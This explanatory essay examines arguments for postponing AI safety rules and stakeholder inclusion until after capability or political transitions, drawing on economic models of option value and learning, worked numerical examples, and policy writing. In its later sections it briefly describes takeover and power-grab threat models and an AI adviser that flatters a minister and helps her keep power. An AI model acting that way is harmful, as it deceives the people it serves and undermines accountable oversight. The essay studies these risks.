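# Postponing AI safety and stakeholder inclusion until after a transition

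## What is being postponed, until when, and at whose request

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), deferral means putting off a measure or a claim until after some large expected change. The measure might be a safety test required of developers, and the claim might be a union's demand for a vote on how an employer uses AI. People who ask for the delay usually name an event to wait for, such as the arrival of more capable AI, a rival country's defeat in the AI race, or a new government taking office. Not all of them promise to take the matter up afterwards. Long before AI, governments and political movements told groups to put off their demands until after independence or a new constitution.

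Waiting is sometimes the right call. Whether it is depends on a few details that people tend to skip when they say "later".

### Two kinds of transition

The transition is the event after which people expect to do the postponed work. A capability transition is the arrival of AI systems far more capable than today's, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht proposes deferring discussion of superintelligence policy because he thinks it will become viable only after the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that do essentially human-level economic work at scale. Before then, he argues, politicians won't listen to proposals of the right size, and nobody can foresee technical progress well enough to write good ones. His argument assumes a gap of some years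 between AGI and superintelligence, and he admits that it won't suit readers who expect AI to move quickly from one to the other.

"After AGI" is also ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, products and workplaces use it. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. The lag may be much shorter for AI, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Someone who agrees to wait for "human-level AI" might be waiting for either of two events with very different forecast dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers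 that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues would choose the event that triggers a policy according to the kind of policy. They say safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it, while labour and education policy can follow economic effects. Language models wrote most of their report under human direction. Sarma and colleagues present it as a synthesis of other people's research, so its claims depend on the evidence in those sources.

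A political transition is a change in who governs or by what rules, such as independence, a new constitution, a new legislature or a new national AI law. The United States will have one in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to pass restrictions. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Democrats plan to introduce bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when developers are liable for harm. But the change is only partial and may not produce the law that people were waiting for. President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) points out.

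A national AI law would also be a political transition, and the White House has pressed state legislators to hold back in favour of one. It also wants preemption, meaning that the national law would override state laws on the same matter. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she liked the idea of a strong federal law but that states had to keep their power to legislate until one existed. No such law existed by the end of November 2026, and the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

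### Safety measures and inclusion

A safety measure is a rule, test, audit or technical safeguard meant to prevent harm from AI. Inclusion means giving the people affected by a decision a real part in making it. Organisations often postpone both "until things settle down", but a reason that justifies delaying one may not justify delaying the other.

Safety measures often improve as people learn more. A test for a failure nobody has yet seen may check for the wrong thing. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give the example of state bills that used the computing power spent on training to identify the largest models. They argue that many more models than the drafters intended have crossed that threshold or soon will, and that computing power may be a poor measure of danger anyway. Lawmakers might have found a better measure if they had waited.

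Inclusion seems to gain less from waiting than safety does. A nurse can learn a good deal about a piece of software from another year of error reports, but the reports do little to settle whether she should have had a vote on buying it, and by then the hospital has already bought it.

A promise to share later may also fail because power has shifted by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources is the same share on average as a 20 percent chance of getting everything, but a country that cares much more about its first fifth than its last will prefer the guarantee. Once one country has won, it can keep everything, so it no longer has that reason to share. Unless the two countries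 bind themselves beforehand, they face a commitment problem, in which neither can believe the other's promise because the winner will gain by breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to states and to power within a country. Applying it to patients or employees is an extrapolation, but it requires only a party that expects to be stronger later.

A safety fix is sometimes more urgent than stakeholder consultation. A developer who discovers that a chatbot is leaking medical records should stop the leak that night and consult the patients about the longer-term design the next month.

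### Three things that "wait" can mean

A person who says "let's wait" may want to postpone making a decision, preparing for it, or enforcing an existing rule. Reasons for postponing one of these often don't support postponing the others.

Postponing a decision means leaving the choice open, which can require a rule now. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody should, at least for a time, send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System, so that humanity can first deliberate about how to govern settlement. Without such an agreement, whoever launches first more or less decides for everyone.

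Postponing preparation means not yet collecting the data, training the staff or building the institutions that a later decision will need. This is sometimes sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value if AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously. But treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten those talks much. Forethought, the research group behind their paper, counts improving slow-moving institutions among the tasks that are feasible only beforehand. Leicht, who wants to hold off on superintelligence policy, still wants preparation to start now on the labour-market effects of AI, fair access to it between countries and governments' ability to understand it.

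Not knowing enough yet is a reason to postpone a decision, but it is usually also a reason to prepare for it faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It describes the gaps in the evidence and then discusses ways to fill them: public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

Postponing enforcement is different because lawmakers have already passed the statute. Dickinson and Frazier recommend what they call a sunrise clause, which delays a statute's effective date until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having the expertise to check what AI developers submit to it. They have a point, since an agency that can't evaluate those submissions provides only the appearance of oversight. But if the legislature never funds that expertise, the condition is never met and the law never takes effect.

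### Delaying the technology is the reverse proposal

People who call for a pause in AI development want the opposite order, with safety coming before the transition. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns safety and the second comes close to inclusion, although buy-in could mean no more than approval in an opinion poll.

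The word "moratorium" is used for both a halt to AI regulation and a halt to AI development. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) makes "the case for an AI moratorium", meaning a halt to regulation. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium. He meant a halt to development, which he thought would make the United States lose its edge over China. Someone could support either halt, both or neither, so it helps to ask what a proposed moratorium would stop.

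A pause deserves the same scrutiny as any other delay. The Future of Life Institute's short statement sets no date and designates no body to judge whether scientists agree. A developer could fairly complain that the wait might never end. People make the same complaint when a government postpones a safety rule.

### Five questions to ask about any delay

A request to postpone AI safety or stakeholder inclusion raises five questions: who asks for the delay, who waits, what event ends the wait, what the asker promises, and what leverage the waiting group keeps. Leverage here means the group's ability to penalize those in power if they break the promise.

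Imagine a hospital that starts using an AI system to sort chest X-rays so that the radiologist sees the most urgent ones first. A patients' group asks for a seat on the board that oversees the system. The director says the board has to get the system running smoothly first, and promises the group a seat next year.

The director is asking for the delay, and she would have an easier first year without an outsider in the room. Her reasons may still be good, since a patient member would have almost no local results to look at in the first month. But because she would benefit from the delay, someone else should check whether it is necessary.

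The patients are waiting, though some have much more at stake than others. If the system ranks someone's collapsed lung as routine during the first year, that patient is the one harmed, and he may well not belong to the patients' group.

The director has named two points at which the postponement could end. One is a date, "next year", and the other is "running smoothly", which she would judge herself. The group could instead ask for a trigger, a stated event that makes the postponed measure due, such as the system's ten-thousandth scan.

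Her promise is also unclear. She could keep it by offering a seat with a vote, access to the error reports and the power to suspend the system, or a seat with none of these.

The patients' group also has more leverage in January than in December, so if it wants something in writing, January is the better time to get it. In January the hospital wants goodwill, and the group can go to the newspaper or the health regulator. By December two radiologists have retired, the hospital hasn't replaced them, and the whole rota depends on the software. Switching it off has become very expensive, so the director worries much less about a threat to campaign for that.

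Going through the questions separates the director's request into two parts. Waiting for local data before deciding how cautious the rankings should be seems reasonable, provided there is some interim protection, meaning a safeguard that applies while the full measure is postponed. For example, a radiologist could look at every scan within four hours, whatever its rank. The lack of data is a much weaker reason to keep the seat empty, since somebody has to decide which data to collect.

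### The short case for "later" and for "now"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on thin evidence may produce useless or even harmful policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Both sides can accept that this dilemma exists, but they disagree about which mistake is easier to recover from.

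The case for waiting is that early rules tend to be wrong and then stay. Dickinson and Frazier argue that firms build their business around a statute, and inertia keeps even a bad one in place. A legislature that holds off can still act when it knows more, so waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Dean Ball argued that there would be time to act in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. To think otherwise, he wrote, you have to believe that models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that nobody will control them, and that governments will do nothing while this happens, likely over 6 to 18 months. He found the leap believable but the combination very unlikely, given how fast the American government moved in the pandemic. His statement that available models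 were not dangerous described 2024 and can't settle the matter today. His argument depends on whether a clear warning comes early enough to act on.

One argument for regulating now is that a better rule may never come. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, defended New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would require developers who spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Its critics preferred a uniform federal law. Salib replied that no such law was on offer, that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that it could still override the states later if bad laws multiplied. On that view, passing the bill keeps more options open than waiting does. The other argument concerns irreversibility, the degree to which a step or its harm cannot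 be undone. A legislature can repeal a clumsy statute, even if slowly, but it can't reverse deaths from a disaster. Not everyone can count on more capable AI to repair the harm, even if that AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its overseers intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who had used AI to take over a country would probably be the ones overseeing the more capable AI.

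## Waiting in order to learn more

A legislature that regulates AI early has to guess which harms will turn up, who will cause them and what would stop them. The state bills that identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them show how quickly such a guess can become outdated. Early rules can also discourage innovation before anyone enforces them. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability law became possible. Promising to regulate later wouldn't remove this effect, though, because it would prolong firms' uncertainty.

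Waiting to write a rule could let us learn enough to write a better one. In the 1970s, economists studied a version of the question of whether to wait, for wilderness and forests. Their answer supports postponing rules less than it first appears to.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop wild land, given that development is irreversible and its consequences will become clearer with time. A chapter in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* credits the idea to them and to Henry, who published in the same year, and explains it using the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming.

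Suppose the cleared land is certain to yield 100. The forest is worth 160 if its plants turn out to contain something useful and 20 if they don't, with even odds, so it is worth 90 on average. If the owner has to choose today, clearing is the better choice. If he can instead wait a year for a botanist's report, he will keep the forest, worth 160, if the report is good, and clear it if the report is bad, which yields 90 because the delay loses him 10 in crops. Waiting is therefore worth 125 on average, 25 more than the best choice he could make today. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value because "option value" has another meaning in environmental economics.

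The owner gains from waiting only because he can't regrow the forest and the botanist will tell him something. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. Someone who wants to postpone an AI rule in order to learn should be able to say what they expect to learn and who is collecting the information. If no company reports incidents and no agency runs tests during a year's delay, lawmakers may know little more at the end of it.

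Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, a later defence of option value, stress that immediate development can still be the best choice, because the value of waiting is only one consideration. There is little evidence on how large that value is. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

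For AI, the most obvious counterpart to clearing the forest is letting a technology spread through schools, hospitals and offices that will then find it hard to give up. A rule that holds the technology back corresponds to keeping the forest. On that reading, option value supports adopting the rule early. It supports postponing the rule only if the rule is harder to undo than the harm, which is roughly what Dickinson and Frazier believe when they warn that bad statutes stay in place.

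Acting and waiting are sometimes both hard to undo. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens if they don't cut them. Some AI rules are easier to undo than others. If a legislature repeals a duty to report incidents, firms will only have spent some hours on paperwork. But lifting a five-year ban on AI diagnosis would not undo the harm to patients whose cancers the software would have caught.

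### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses nuclear reactors as one example. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into submarines, and private companies then built on that work for civilian power. The light-water design kept improving while the alternatives fell behind, and it was widespread by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Similarly, researchers have known for decades that petrol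 cars pollute more than electric ones, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

Gans also describes cases in which late control worked. Governments moved industry off leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants even though the substitutes cost more at the time, and regulation encouraged the research that improved those substitutes. So lawmakers don't always lose control by waiting. The important factor is how likely they are to still have it when they want it, and that probability can be included in a calculation.

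### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs *c* and guards against a danger that is real with probability *p*. If lawmakers act now, they bear the cost *c* whether or not the danger is real. If they wait, they learn whether it is real, but a real danger does interim harm *h* in the meantime. The probability that they can still impose the rule then, at the same cost *c*, is only *q*. If they can't, the full harm *H* follows.

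Cost of acting now = *c*

Expected cost of waiting = *p*[*h* + *qc* + (1 − *q*)*H*]

If *p* = 0.2, *c* = 10, *h* = 5 and *H* = 100, whether to wait depends on *q*, the chance of being able to act later. When *q* = 1, waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3, compared with 10 for acting now. Waiting does better because in 80 percent of cases the danger is a false alarm and no rule is needed. When *q* = 0.5, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.2 × (5 + 5 + 50) = 12, so acting now is better. The two options are equal at *q* ≈ 0.61.

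"We can always regulate later" is therefore a claim that *q* is close to 1. That claim deserves as much scrutiny as a claim about how likely the danger is, because a richer industry or a public that depends on the product could lower *q* a lot.

With these numbers, *q* affects the choice only when *p* is between about 0.095 and two-thirds. Below that range, waiting is better even if the rule can never come later, because the danger is too unlikely to justify spending 10 on it. Above that range, acting now is better even when *q* = 1, because lawmakers will probably need the rule anyway, and in that case waiting only adds the interim harm.

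The formula leaves out a lot. In it, an early rule prevents both *h* and *H*, and a late rule still prevents all of *H*. The rule costs the same at either date, and repealing it saves nothing. Waiting reveals the whole truth at no cost. The formula also treats *q* as fixed, although a frightening accident might make lawmakers more willing to act. Finally, it adds everyone's losses together, although a developer may pay *c* while strangers suffer *h* and *H*.

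Changing one assumption at a time can move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Expected cost of acting now | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 0.61 |
| An early rule prevents only 80 percent of the harm, a later rule all of it | 14.2 | 0.38 |
| After a false alarm, lawmakers repeal the early rule when it has cost 4 | 5.2 | 0.88 |
| The full harm is 1,000 instead of 100 | 10 | 0.96 |

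Clumsy early rules make waiting more attractive, which is the argument from ignorance expressed in numbers. Waiting is less attractive if lawmakers can repeal a mistaken rule or if the disaster would be bigger. With a full harm of 1,000, lawmakers should wait only if they are almost sure they can act later.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the worked example the truth simply arrives. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about whether it would.

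Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have harmful uses across a number of sectors. If it does, some sectors already using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. People learn just from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming.

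A planner who cares about the whole of society should adopt the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the current probability that a disaster is coming, multiplied by the rate at which it would arrive, the chance of being stuck with the technology, and the value of the lost output and lasting damage. The probability that a disaster is coming falls as years pass without one. So the sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

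In the paper's numerical illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it happened, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Twenty years without a disaster only lower its probability from 20 percent to about 8, so the planner has reason to be patient.

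In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage if it went wrong, and because so much of its benefit lies far in the future that a few years' delay loses comparatively little of it. This result depends on damage growing along with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that the uncertainty about their parameters is huge, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to use as a schedule.

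Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman favor taxes that differ by sector, and suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a set period if governments can't manage such taxes.

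Gans replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about how people learn, which he calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, people find out whether AI is harmful only by using it, and the more they use it, the more likely any harm is to show.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 per period. Using it everywhere for one period loses 0.5 on average (10 minus 10.5), so a planner who couldn't learn anything wouldn't use it. But using it everywhere also reveals whether it is harmful. If the planner can withdraw a harmful AI after the first period, there is a 65 percent chance of another 10 in the second, which brings the expected total to 6, ignoring discounting. The planner should therefore adopt AI at once, even while expecting to lose from the first period.

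If adoption is instead permanent, using AI everywhere loses 1 over the two periods, because the planner can't stop using it if it turns out to be harmful. Using it in half the economy first, and in the rest only if no harm appears, gains 1. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder.

So the disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about whether information arrives without anyone using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann had already drawn this distinction in 1985. Somebody has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but a biologist can study whether a plant has medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest. They thought that uncertainty about environmental harm was usually more like the plant example. They also asked how much development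 people need before they learn anything, since people can drill a few exploratory wells without building a whole oil field. The same question matters for AI.

AI seems to have some harms that testing can reveal before release and others that are hard to detect without use. A laboratory can test in advance whether a model helps people break into computer networks, but it can't easily find out how ten years of doing homework with the model affects pupils. Gans thinks that testing in advance suits drugs and building materials better than products that interact with human behaviour, such as a social media algorithm whose first effects look innocuous. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Both papers therefore leave some room for limited early use under observation. The case for learning by use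 is weakest where a single failure would do most of the damage, because people would then learn about the danger too late to avoid it.

In his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans goes further, arguing that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. His main case assumes the harm is modest enough that two rounds of successful research would make even a harmful technology worth using. This assumption fits a faulty hiring tool much better than it fits a catastrophe.

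### When the company knows more than the regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, doubt that payments afterwards are enough, since limited liability caps what a company can lose. They also drop the assumption that everybody learns the same things, and model a company that learns in private as it develops a technology. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The company is also keener to continue than the regulator is, perhaps because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

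Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case. They find that it combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on how far the company may go, and no additional tax below the limit. Below the limit, the company is free to stop when it gets bad news. Because the company is keener to continue than the regulator, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the company does. The limit is needed because the company grows more confident as long as nothing goes wrong, and it may become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and show that, under a simple tax without a limit, it can lead to unboundedly bad results for the regulator.

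A regulator who postpones the limit until she knows more is relying on the company's judgement, and she may learn little from a run of quiet years about whether that judgement is sound. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't want to freeze the technology, however. When the regulator is also learning, they would have her adjust the limit according to her own beliefs, so her expertise matters a great deal.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by use and learning by waiting. People learn from scaling up a technology, but some side effects may become visible only with time. The best worst-case policy is again a cap, but it now changes over time. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given everything she has learned, and the company may choose any level up to it.

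They also ask whether the regulator would stick to her policy, since she may lose her reason to enforce it once the technology has advanced. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace. The model examines whether she would want to stick to the policy but assumes that she still has the power to do so, which amounts to setting *q* at 1.

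In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. This is their interpretation of events, not a result of their model. A good outcome also doesn't prove that going ahead was the right decision. In the worked example, acting early is correct when *q* = 0.5, even though four out of five dangers are false alarms.

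They leave it to democratic deliberation to settle where the limits should be and who should decide. Better data alone couldn't answer these questions, because setting a cap means weighing the benefits some people would lose against the risks others would face.

Most of these models delay the technology, not the rules for it. For Acemoglu and Lensman, waiting means that a school or hospital doesn't use AI yet. Firms would adopt it too quickly on their own, so somebody has to impose the wait early. A speed limit likewise has to exist before a company reaches it. This work therefore doesn't support postponing AI rules. Gans gives more support for regulating later, because in his reversible case fast adoption reveals the harm and the regulator then withdraws the product, though this only works if she is able to withdraw it.

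### Leicht's case for preparing first

In March 2025, Leicht made a narrower argument for waiting in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. It applies to detailed policy for superintelligence, not to rules for the systems in use today. He expects policy to matter enormously because governments could influence how companies develop superintelligence, whether one country or several control it, and whether anyone pursues it at all. Governments could do this partly because advanced systems need so much computing power and electricity that they are hard to hide.

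But he doubts that anyone can write good proposals yet. He thinks those made so far have been easy to misinterpret and have mostly turned out not to apply. In the worked example, this corresponds to an early rule that would prevent only a small part of the harm. If an early rule prevented half the harm and a later rule prevented all of it, waiting would be better at any *q* above about 0.03.

He also expects politicians to ignore such proposals until human-level systems are in wide use. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly writes that while AI still looked like another consumer app, it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a laissez-faire attitude made sense.

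But Leicht would leave the big decisions to a later period in which he expects politics to be at its most volatile. Large numbers of laid-off office workers could push governments into crackdowns or social programmes they can't afford. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, or strike at a rival before it gets further ahead. Slow-moving governments could face too many alarms at once to tell which ones matter, and a shock that finally moved legislators might come too late for them to build the capacity to respond.

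His answer to this is the preparatory work. He wants research into AI's effects on jobs and early talks about them with political parties and unions, before the subject becomes partisan. He suggests agreements that let more countries use American or Chinese models, or competitive open-source alternatives, so that fewer governments feel cornered. He also wants substantial government reform, good information for a broad range of policymakers, and more public employees who understand AI.

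Most of this amounts to raising *q*, and much of it would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball similarly favoured measures that people are unlikely to regret. He took seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon but considered most current proposals for governing it premature. He put more weight than Leicht does on layered technical defences and private governance.

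Leicht's list of preparations doesn't require developers to tell governments what they know, though his own argument seems to call for this. If proposals fail today because nobody knows enough about the technology, governments need a way to find out what developers know. Without such a requirement, even a well-staffed ministry might learn about a dangerous capability only after a company had released it.

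## Leaving problems for more capable AI to solve

Leicht would postpone superintelligence policy because people will know more later. Others would wait because they think humans may not have to do the work at all, which is a bolder claim. If AI will soon be far better than people at research, it seems wasteful to spend years on a problem it could solve in an afternoon.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse present this reasoning as a dilemma before arguing against it. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and any plans for governing space or preventing dictatorship will go unused. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems. On this reasoning, early planning achieves nothing in either case, so only alignment needs work now.

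They partly agree, and give the example of searching for drug candidates by hand. A chemist's work today could still save someone who falls ill next year, but if AI will soon find far more candidates than she can, she has little reason to stockpile them for 2040.

The dilemma also relies on a generous meaning of "aligned". An AI that reliably does what its overseers intend will solve the problems they want solved, but it will also help them run a surveillance system if they want one. In the comments on the forum essay *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, one reader wrote that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems itself. The essay's author replied that people use "alignment" both for an AI that works out ethics and then behaves ethically and for an AI that does what people want, and that almost nobody was working on the ethical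 kind. With the other kind, the case for waiting also assumes that whoever controls the AI wants these problems solved and asks in time.

### Problems that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably fit a century's worth of technological progress into less than ten years. People wouldn't think or negotiate ten times faster, though. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The order in which technologies arrive would matter a great deal. If a dangerous technology came six months before the AI that could help manage it, the world would go through about five years of progress, at today's pace, before that help arrived.

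AI that can disrupt a society's ability to reason together, for example through persuasion, may come before AI that can help anyone govern such systems. A power grab could also come early, since it might need only AI of intermediate ability, and the winners would then control any superintelligence that followed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power by itself, because AI can take over more easily with help from people in powerful positions.

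Governments are also setting precedents now for technologies that will matter later. The norms and laws they are writing on autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones countries build. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A bad agreement could last just as long, so the space example supports negotiating early only if today's negotiators have a fair idea of what a good agreement would contain.

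Some work takes years however good the AI's advice is. Treaties are slow to negotiate, and officials have to learn enough about a subject to make decisions on it, which they may not be able to do in time once progress speeds up. Terms of office also cause delay. If a century of technological change were compressed into a decade, an American president would be in office for the equivalent of forty years of it in a single term. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to work now on getting responsible leaders into government and AI companies. Agreements that depend on nobody knowing who will win the AI race also have to be made early.

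Early work can also change the help AI gives. Collecting good data on a problem or writing down precise questions about it could let AI help some months sooner. A ministry whose procurement or privacy rules keep advanced AI off its computers might have no such help when it needs it, and officials who distrust the technology might ignore correct advice. An AI adviser could flatter a minister and help her hold on to power, or it could question her assumptions and refuse to serve her narrow interests. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set there could carry over to superintelligent advisers. Choices people make before such advisers exist may also affect whether most of the public can consult them or only a few company heads.

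MacAskill and Moorhouse would still leave some problems for later. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late in the period of rapid progress, so they see limited value in preparing for either now. But they would like a few people to develop expertise in them, because these technologies could affect other problems.

### When an hour of work is worth most

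The exceptions show which work has to start early, but not how much an hour of early work is worth compared with an hour later on. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) makes that comparison for work on threats to humanity's survival and long-term future.

His reason for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Tools that arrive later might also have made the job much easier.

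Ord's reasons for starting early mostly concern other kinds of work. The sooner a movement corrects a wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. People who get training early in their careers can use it for longer. An hour spent on recruiting now could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about how much this last point matters, since examples from business suggested a time scale of a couple of years at most.

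He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much now. Suppose an hour of specific research is worth 1 today and 10 later, and *q* is again the chance of still being able to act then. Waiting is worth 10*q*, which exceeds 1 when *q* is above 0.1.

That is a strong argument for postponing specific research, and it gets stronger if AI does the later work, since the ratio could then be far higher than ten. But no ratio helps when *q* is zero. If a dictator who controls the AI has already taken over a country, later research on preventing dictatorship can't prevent that takeover, however good the research is.

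Ord wrote in 2014, when the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended spending a decade building the movement and choosing its direction, and doing more research on specific risks in the decades after that. On this schedule, the time for direct research began around 2024.

It may be more urgent than he expected. Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #193* (2026). Companies selling shares have reasons to list every conceivable risk, so this isn't a forecast. Still, someone who thinks superintelligence is only a few years away has much less reason to worry about nearsightedness, and little time for recruiting to pay off.

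### The argument that research now won't work either

The forum essay agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse that solving alignment would leave other serious problems, but its author doubts that research will solve them in time. These problems include misuse of AI, people gradually losing influence to machines, and mistakes about ethics, including about the moral status of AI systems. The author thinks nobody can tell how much progress they are making on such problems, and that philosophers have made depressingly little progress on similar questions in 300 years. In the author's view, another ten years of papers probably won't be enough, especially since getting even one of the problems wrong could be catastrophic.

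The essay considers four alternatives. People could study which research would help with all the problems at once, although the author expects the returns to fall quickly. They could pause AI development until they have solutions. They could build human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and stop before superintelligence. Or they could try to steer superintelligence towards solving the problems.

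The author prefers a pause but doubts that one is achievable or would even help. The author also expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, so superintelligence would probably arrive before human-level AI could help with philosophy. Training an AI to be good at philosophy is hard because people can't reliably judge the best work. An expert can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, but may not be able to say whether Kant was better than Hume.

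This argument is more convincing for ethics than for the rest of the list. Another reader objected that most of the problems looked soluble and that some were matters of governance. Stopping criminals from misusing AI, for instance, doesn't require three centuries of philosophical work. A further comment was that several companies and governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, but none had. Such an effort might not succeed, but since no one has tried it, it is hard to conclude from slow progress so far that research can't work.

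### What happened when AI worked on AI safety

The dilemma is at least a reason to work on alignment now, but AI companies plan to hand much of that work to AI as well. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the companies have effectively admitted they will have to leave safety work to AI once AI can improve itself, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than humans. He hopes instead for a model that is as good at alignment research as his field is and that people can trust to do it well, which he considers a much easier goal.

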